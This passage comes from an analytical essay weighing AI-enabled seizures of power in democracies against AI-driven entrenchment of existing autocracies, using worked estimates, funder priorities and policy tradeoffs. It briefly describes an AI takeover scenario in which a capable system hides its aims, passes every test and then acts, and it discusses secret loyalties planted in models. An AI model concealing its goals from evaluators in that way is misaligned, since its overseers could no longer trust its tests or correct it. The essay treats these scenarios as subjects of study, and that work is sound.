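c is close to the result of an earlier example, in which people lost 14 years of democracy out of 50 to entrenchment. p_s is half of Davidson's rough estimate of 10%. The host of Cognitive Revolution gives his figure for the risk without AI as perhaps 2%. The calculation treats both outcomes as equally long and equally harsh for each person affected.

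The expected loss from entrenchment is 0.5 × 1 billion × 0.3, or 150 million people. If a seizure never spread beyond the United States, the expected loss would be 5% of 340 million, or 17 million, and entrenchment would be almost nine times as bad. If g is the chance that a seizure becomes worldwide, the two losses are equal when 0.34 + 7.9g = 3 (in billions of people). On these numbers, a seizure is therefore worse only if g is more than about one third.

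That threshold moves a great deal when one of the guesses changes.

| Change to the example | Chance of worldwide reach at which the two are equal |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| p_s is 8%, the extra risk from AI in the podcast's summary | 19% |
| p_s is 2.5% | 72% |
| p_e is 20% | 11% |
| n_e is 1.4 billion, the population of China | 49% |
| c is 0.18, because fewer autocracies would have democratised anyway | 18% |
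| The seizure does twice as much harm to each person | 15% |
| The seizure also costs 300 million people in autocracies their later freedom | 30% |

If p_s is below about 1.8%, entrenchment is worse even if a seizure would certainly become worldwide.

The formula also makes the seizure look worse by the way it counts people. For entrenchment it includes only those who would otherwise have become free. For a worldwide seizure it includes everyone, although about 6 billion of the 7.9 billion people outside the United States already live in autocracies. Counting the other 1.9 billion and only 30% of the 6 billion reduces the total to 3.7 billion and raises the threshold from 34% to about 72%. One could defend the original count by arguing that a world dictatorship would make life worse even for people who already live under a dictator, because they could no longer flee abroad. But then the two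 outcomes would no longer be equally harsh, and the difference would need its own estimate.

### Is worldwide reach too speculative?

Critics can object that a seizure in a leading AI democracy looks worse only because it might lead to one country controlling the whole world. No country has ever done so, even though several have had large technological leads.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, is the most detailed attempt to model whether a lead in AI would last. It simulates two rival economies, one with a head start of 3 to 24 months. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, which produces data that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Against this, the follower copies the leader's technology and builds up its own capacity.

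In about half of the 4,000 simulated runs, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower after 20 years, and the gap closed in only about a fifth of runs. In 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap, the leader's advantage in AI quality was self-reinforcing, as in an intelligence explosion. Sytsma also tested responses by the follower that began once the leader was five times as rich. A strong effort to limit the leader's access to chips and slow its expansion prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of runs with one.

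These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma had no data on how fast an AI lead would grow or shrink. The model draws that rate at random from a range between a 30% yearly decline and 50% yearly growth, so more than 60% of the runs began with a self-reinforcing lead. A different range would have produced different results. The model also leaves out alliances and assumes that AI systems do what their owners want. It makes a lasting economic lead plausible if AI can improve itself quickly, but it doesn't show that such a lead is likely or that the leader would rule anyone else.

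A one-in-three chance of worldwide reach is fairly demanding. The United States would need a decisive lead at the time of the seizure, the ruler would have to keep that lead despite copying and sabotage, and he would have to overcome or outlast other countries' nuclear weapons. For all three to have a one-in-three chance, each would need a chance of about 70%, assuming the earlier ones were met.

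Defenders of the argument can reply that these chances apply only after someone has used AI to overthrow a major democracy. AI would have to be very powerful for that to happen, so a decisive lead would be more likely than it seems today. This is a good reply for some routes to power but not others. An elected president could remove checks on his power with AI only a little better than his opponents', and his success would be little evidence of an American lead over China. The seizures that need the least AI are probably the most likely to happen, but they are also the least likely to become worldwide.

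For example, suppose the 5% chance of a seizure is made up of a 4% chance that a president gradually takes over and a 1% chance that someone with a decisive lead in AI does. If the first kind of takeover has a 5% chance of worldwide reach and the second has a 60% chance, the average chance is 16%, about half of what the original example requires.

Alternatively, a dictator in Washington might dominate only the countries that depend on American weapons and AI. If he were certain to take over every other democracy but no autocracy, he would rule another 1.9 billion people. In the formula, that is equivalent to a 24% chance of ruling everyone.

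An existing autocracy could also become dominant. Amodei fears this of China, which Forethought names as a possible future leader in AI. If the example includes a 1% chance that an entrenched Chinese regime would come to dominate the other 6.8 billion people, the expected loss from entrenchment rises by 68 million, and the threshold rises from 34% to 51%. The argument from worldwide reach is therefore a reason to worry about whoever leads in AI, and it supports worrying more about a seizure than about entrenchment only while the leader is a democracy.

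### Entrenchment is already happening

Another objection is that documented harm should take priority over hypothetical harm, since autocrats are using AI against their people now and nobody has used it to overthrow a democracy. Chinese police already use facial recognition to limit protests, and most people in the world live under autocracy.

Present repression is good evidence of present harm but weaker evidence of entrenchment. Studies have not yet found that digital tools reliably affect how long regimes last, and several rulers with extensive digital controls have fallen since 2011. The 50% chance of entrenchment in the example depends on AI becoming much stronger, as does the chance of a seizure. American democracy has also weakened, according to V-Dem's ratings.

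The objection is stronger if AI progress is slow. Autocrats could still use modest improvements in surveillance to delay democratisation, depriving people of years of freedom, but a seizure that needed an automated army would not happen. People who expect slow progress therefore have reason to prioritise preventing entrenchment, even if they accept every argument about the consequences of a seizure.

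Forethought replies that safeguards against AI-enabled coups have to be ready before AI can help with one, so waiting for evidence could mean acting too late. The same applies to entrenchment, because an opposition can't easily demand limits on surveillance after the ruler has used it to find all its members.

### Democratic institutions might partly survive

A dictator who took over the United States would face fifty state governments, thousands of judges, private media and a population used to voting, and some of these might continue to limit his power. Orbán had 16 years to weaken Hungary's institutions and still lost an election. A new American ruler might at first have less control than Lukashenko does, so each person he ruled might suffer less.

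One reply, suggested by Forethought's account, is that institutions would restrain a ruler only if they still controlled something he needed. If AI did most of the work, strikes and civil disobedience would no longer put pressure on him, and a judge's ruling against him could go unenforced.

In the worked example, the suffering of Americans makes little difference to the comparison. If surviving institutions halved the harm at home, the threshold would rise only from 34% to 36%, because Americans are a small share of the world's population. It would rise much more if those institutions kept the ruler from using American power abroad, for example through Congress's control of the military budget. But foreigners don't vote in American elections, and Americans who could still limit their ruler might use that influence mainly to protect themselves.

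Surviving institutions could also shorten the rule of someone who seized power. If that rule lasted 16 years, as Orbán's government did, and an entrenched autocrat's lasted 50, the seizure would do less expected harm even if it were certain to become worldwide. But someone who controlled the whole world would be unusually hard to remove, so a worldwide seizure is unlikely to be that short.

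## Why writing on AI risk gives more attention to new seizures

Whether a seizure in the United States would do more expected harm than entrenchment elsewhere depends on guesses, and under some reasonable guesses entrenchment would do more. Writers on AI risk and their funders still give most of their attention to seizures. This emphasis might reflect a judgement about harm, but it could also come from where they live, what they can change and which problems they already know how to study.

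### How strong the emphasis is

Funders' priorities are the easiest evidence to check. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for work in twelve areas. Most of these concern AI developers or elected governments. They include ways to detect secret loyalties in AI systems, company rules on what to provide to governments, and AI that follows the law. Another area is oversight of officials who use AI. Longview plans to focus this work on democracies because influencing authoritarian governments' use of AI "seems much less tractable", though it will consider proposals about those governments. Authoritarian states otherwise appear mainly as rivals, and Longview wants allied democracies to build more computing capacity and stay well ahead of them.

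An earlier programme had a similar balance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, the non-profit offered up to $4 million and chose 13 projects. The newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup are tracking AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions, and another team is writing guidance for American antitrust agencies. One project does cover existing autocracies, and includes a risk index for every type of government and a record of how AI contributes to autocratization.

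80,000 Hours puts extreme power concentration in its highest priority group but only "sometimes" recommends working on stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia or forever. It notes that almost six billion people live without free and fair elections, then sets its main scenario in the United States.

These works are not fully independent. 80,000 Hours' earlier profile, *AI-enabled power grabs*, relies largely on Forethought's report on coups, and Hadshar worked on both that report and the newer profile. Agreement among the three therefore partly reflects the views of one small group.

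There are exceptions. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) starts with dictators already in power, who could use AI to entrench their rule, "perhaps indefinitely". The organization's profile of stable totalitarianism describes a route called "one country is lost", in which the government of one large country uses surveillance and AI to rule its population forever. 80,000 Hours adds that such a government could buy, copy or steal the technology instead of inventing it.

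Warnings about China are also common, but they often concern what China might do to the rest of the world. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears, partly for that reason. The forum post *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* considers how a Chinese lead would affect the chances of war, of an AI takeover and of a good long-term future. The survival of ordinary dictatorships, such as those in Belarus or Equatorial Guinea, gets much less attention.

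Slow changes also get less attention than deliberate plots. According to the LessWrong post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, researchers have neglected the gradual loss of most people's influence, and there is a better than even chance that the present path leads to stable autocracy. That estimate is a personal guess about the world as a whole, so it isn't a forecast for today's autocracies.

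### A low estimate for a different outcome

80,000 Hours gives stable totalitarianism a lower priority partly because it thinks the outcome is unlikely. It roughly estimates that over the next century there is a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds, which together give a probability of about 0.3%.

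The last step requires a ruler to gain a decisive advantage over his rivals as well as to entrench himself. A dictator who is content to rule his own country doesn't need that advantage, so the calculation leaves out the "one country is lost" route. Suppose that, once the technology existed, at least one of today's autocrats would certainly try to make his rule permanent, and that there was an even chance of at least one succeeding at home. Those two figures are invented, but with the same 25% for the first step they give 12.5%, which is 40 times the original result. The outcome would no longer be improbable, though the harm would be smaller because other countries would stay free.

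The estimate has also risen sharply, to about one in 330. The researcher David Althaus responded to an earlier version of the profile that, by his account, put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about one in 30,000. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, he put the chance of such a regime controlling a substantial part of humanity's future considerably higher than that, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. He suggested that he might disagree with 80,000 Hours about how far other countries' interests would lead them to resist.

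### Influence, and who has it

The best-documented reason for the emphasis on new seizures is Longview's, that authoritarian governments are hard to influence. An American AI company can change its rules within weeks, and a researcher who knows its staff can argue for the change, but she has no similar way to reach Iran's interior ministry. 80,000 Hours points out that totalitarian regimes have fallen through war, resistance and the deaths of dictators, that most of its readers can't affect any of these, and that trying would be seriously risky.

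This reason is weaker for autocrats who depend on American suppliers. Anthropic stopped surveillance operations that were using its models, and American companies will operate many of the chips in the Gulf. If those companies' contracts banned political surveillance, the ban could protect people under existing autocrats, and an advocate for it would be talking to the same executives who decide how to prevent secret loyalties. The advocate would have much less influence over a government that buys Chinese systems or runs a downloaded model.

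### The resemblance to AI takeover

The field of AI risk developed around the fear that AI systems would pursue their own goals and take power from humans. 80,000 Hours still rates this as its top problem, and argues that some of the same dynamics could let the people who control AI take power. In the takeover scenario, a very capable system hides its aims, passes every test and then acts. The secret loyalty scenario is similar, except that the hidden aims are an executive's.

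A researcher who has studied deceptive AI therefore already knows much of what she needs to study a seizure by a company. Studying entrenchment requires knowledge that few people trained in machine learning have, such as how a police ministry chooses its targets or why a ruling family stays united. This probably explains much of the emphasis on new seizures, but it has no bearing on which outcome is more likely.

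The resemblance also makes some work more attractive to funders. 80,000 Hours notes that auditing a model's goals reduces the risk of both AI takeover and human takeover. A funder who is unsure which to worry about more can pay for audits without deciding. A study of succession in Central Asian dictatorships, by contrast, would not also reduce the risk of AI takeover.

### Remedies that developers can apply

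Engineers can work on the problem of secret loyalties. Longview suggests keeping auditable records of training data, controlling who can alter a model, and checking a model's weights against an independent registry. 80,000 Hours thinks audits and better internal security at AI companies "seem quite tractable", but it also says that nobody yet knows what works, because so few people have tried anything.

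Forethought's list of safeguards is explicitly for democracies, and many of the safeguards depend on an independent institution. One example is AI that obeys the law. Longview asks how a model should treat an order that looks valid but that a court would probably strike down, and how it should treat a lawful order that would concentrate power. In the United States, a court could eventually rule on the first kind of order. In Belarus, Lukashenko controls both the legislature and the courts, so almost any order he gave could be lawful, and a model trained to obey the law would carry it out.

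This is a sensible reason for a developer to begin with democracies, but developers can still act elsewhere by refusing to sell, writing limits into contracts or training models to decline certain work for any government.

### Scholars of autocracy

Outside the field of AI risk, entrenched autocrats probably get more attention than new seizures. V-Dem alone draws on thousands of experts, and 80,000 Hours says many other organisations work on democratic decline, including Freedom House and several Washington think tanks, such as the Carnegie Endowment. 80,000 Hours estimates, with great uncertainty, that such work receives between $10 million and $100 million a year. In September 2025 it knew of one public round of grants for work on power concentration through AI, worth $4 million, and some private money. Economists and political scientists, rather than specialists in AI risk, carried out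 the main studies of Chinese facial recognition and of digital repression.

Someone choosing a career could reasonably decide to work on AI-enabled coups because existing autocracies seem to have enough experts and coups too few. But the experts on autocracy mostly study the technology that autocrats have now. 80,000 Hours believes that almost none of the institutions it lists are considering how a technological breakthrough could bring back large-scale conquest and make a regime permanent, and it knows of nobody who works entirely on stable totalitarianism. Entrenchment by much stronger AI therefore gets little attention, as researchers on autocracy and on AI risk can each assume that the other group covers it.

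### Future systems, small budgets and quick results

Longview tells applicants to consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at almost every mental task, and not to fixate on mid-2026 AI. It also wants proposals to focus on extreme concentration of power through AI rather than on existing inequalities or technology policy in general. Much of what autocrats do today would not meet these criteria. Turkey's prosecution of İmamoğlu needed almost no AI, and the cameras Iran uses to enforce its headscarf rules look like a present human-rights problem.

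These funders' preference for work on future AI can't fully explain the emphasis on new seizures, because future AI could help rulers who already hold power just as much. The preference explains why they are less interested in studies of today's surveillance cameras, but not why hardly anyone has estimated what a far more capable system would do for the Saudi monarchy.

How small fields are funded may be part of the reason. When a few dozen people work on a subject, one influential report and two or three funders can largely set its agenda. Longview looks for projects that produce useful results within months. A team can design a test for hidden loyalties and run it on a model in that time, but fieldwork in a dictatorship is slow and can endanger participants. This explanation is an inference from the terms of the grants, as no funder gives it as a reason for favoring work on democracies.

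### The charge of parochialism

According to the forum post *AI enabled coups will happen first in developing countries*, such coups "won't debut in Washington or Beijing" but will appear first in countries that use frontier AI without producing it, where the safeguards that protect people in the producing countries don't reach. If so, researchers who focus on the White House will miss the early cases that everyone could learn from.

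The history of coups gives this prediction some support. Most successful coups since 2020 have taken place in Africa, while rich and long-established democracies have almost never fallen to one. The consultant in Mali showed that one person can build a national surveillance tool in a poor country with an American company's model. But automated armies, on which several of Forethought's scenarios depend, will probably appear first in rich countries or countries at war. The prediction is more convincing for coups in which plotters use AI to plan, hack or spread false reports that they have already won.

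A broader criticism is that writing on AI risk ignores people who already live under autocrats. Many writers on AI and power live in the United States or Britain, and the loss they describe most vividly is one they would suffer themselves. Familiarity could make that loss seem larger or more urgent than the continued loss of freedom in Iran.

Defenders of the emphasis can reasonably reply that a dictator in Washington might come to dominate other countries, which a ruler like Obiang could not, and that money does more good where it can change something than where it only shows concern. These are reasons to put more effort into preventing new seizures, but they don't justify neglecting research on entrenched autocrats. Someone in Washington with no influence over Lukashenko can still estimate how long his regime would last with better AI, just as Geddes and her colleagues measured how long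 past regimes lasted even though they could not change those regimes. Until someone makes such estimates, funders will be choosing between two risks after studying mainly one.

### The charge that fear of autocrats feeds a race

Other critics think writers on AI risk worry about foreign autocrats too much, or in the wrong way. Amodei argues that democracies must stay ahead of China because the Party might use powerful AI to dominate the world. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with him about restricting chip exports but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing is unlikely to produce good outcomes. He also objects to Amodei's commitment to racing and to Amodei's insistence that others will go ahead regardless.

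International-relations scholars call the underlying problem the *security dilemma*. One state arms itself for defence, its rival can't be sure of the motive and arms itself too, and both end up less safe. With AI, each side might also cut short the testing of its systems to stay ahead.

Part of the argument for a race also assumes that China would try to rule other countries. The Chinese government's repression of its own citizens is good evidence that it would use AI to repress them more effectively, but weaker evidence that it would try to rule anyone else. Someone who fears mainly for Chinese dissidents has little reason to support an American race, because an American victory would not by itself free them.

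A defender can reply that some autocracies attack their neighbours, as Russia did in 2022, and that nobody can be certain of China's intentions. Restricting chip exports also differs from racing because it slows the rival without requiring the leader to speed up, and a government with a longer lead can be more careful. Companies may not use the extra time for caution, however, since they also compete with one another.

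Fear of a coup at home could also intensify a race. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's report suggested, without endorsing the idea, that leaders might respond to the risk by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies and speeding up the race with China so that they end up in control. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that publicity could inspire ambitious people to seize power or start a scramble for it, and advises most readers to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

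Fear of foreign autocrats could also help cause a seizure of power at home. In the fictional story of Apex AI, the government merges all American AI development because it fears China, and the merger gives a few executives a chance to seize power. The arguments for strong democratic AI and for limits on whoever controls it should therefore be made together, as Amodei does.

### What each priority recommends

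People who worry most about a seizure want limits on developers and governments at home. Besides audits, 80,000 Hours suggests protecting whistleblowers, giving Congress and auditors access to the best AI, and writing contracts between companies and governments so that neither gains too much influence. Longview is interested in requiring government agencies to keep their exchanges with AI as official records, which courts or legislators could later inspect.

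Someone who worries most about existing autocrats would start with export controls on chips, rules on the trade in surveillance systems, and support for dissidents. That support could include encryption and tools for detecting manipulated material, which 80,000 Hours lists among technologies that might protect people from oppressive governments. It also warns that criminals can use encryption and that a dictator could use better cybersecurity to protect his AI projects from outside interference.

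| Policy | Effect on the risk of a seizure in a democracy | Effect on an existing autocrat |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties | Lower it | Little, or they help him trust his own systems |
| AI trained to obey the law | Lowers it while courts are independent | Little, because he controls the law |
| Export controls on chips | Little direct effect | Hold back his frontier AI more than his surveillance, which needs few chips |
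| Rules on selling surveillance systems | Little, unless they also bind the police at home | Hurt him if he buys from the West, but he can turn to Chinese sellers |
| Encryption and ways round censorship | Help an opposition to organise | Make dissent safer, unless he can ban them or get into people's phones |
| One national AI project | Raises it | May keep democracies' AI ahead of his |
| More computing capacity in several democracies | Lowers it, because no one country holds it all | Helps democracies stay ahead of him |

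The single national project is the only policy in the table that puts the two priorities in direct conflict. Longview and 80,000 Hours both favour spreading computing capacity among democracies instead, which would serve both priorities.

Tighter security at AI companies makes it harder for an insider to plant a secret loyalty in a model and for a foreign government to steal one. But it also slows the spread of new abilities to other companies, which concentrates power somewhat. 80,000 Hours expects the benefits to outweigh this drawback. Government oversight of AI companies has a similar drawback, because it could make it harder for an executive to seize power but easier for an official to do so.

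Publishing models separates the two priorities less clearly. It keeps a few companies from having all the capable AI, which should make a seizure harder. It gives dissidents systems that no government can switch off, but it also gives the secret police copies that no developer can withdraw. The Future of Life Institute is funding research into safeguards that would still work after someone modifies a published model. If these worked, a developer might be able to release a model that refused to sort intercepted messages by political opinion. The model would still have to distinguish secret police from researchers studying public opinion, and the police could lie about who they were.
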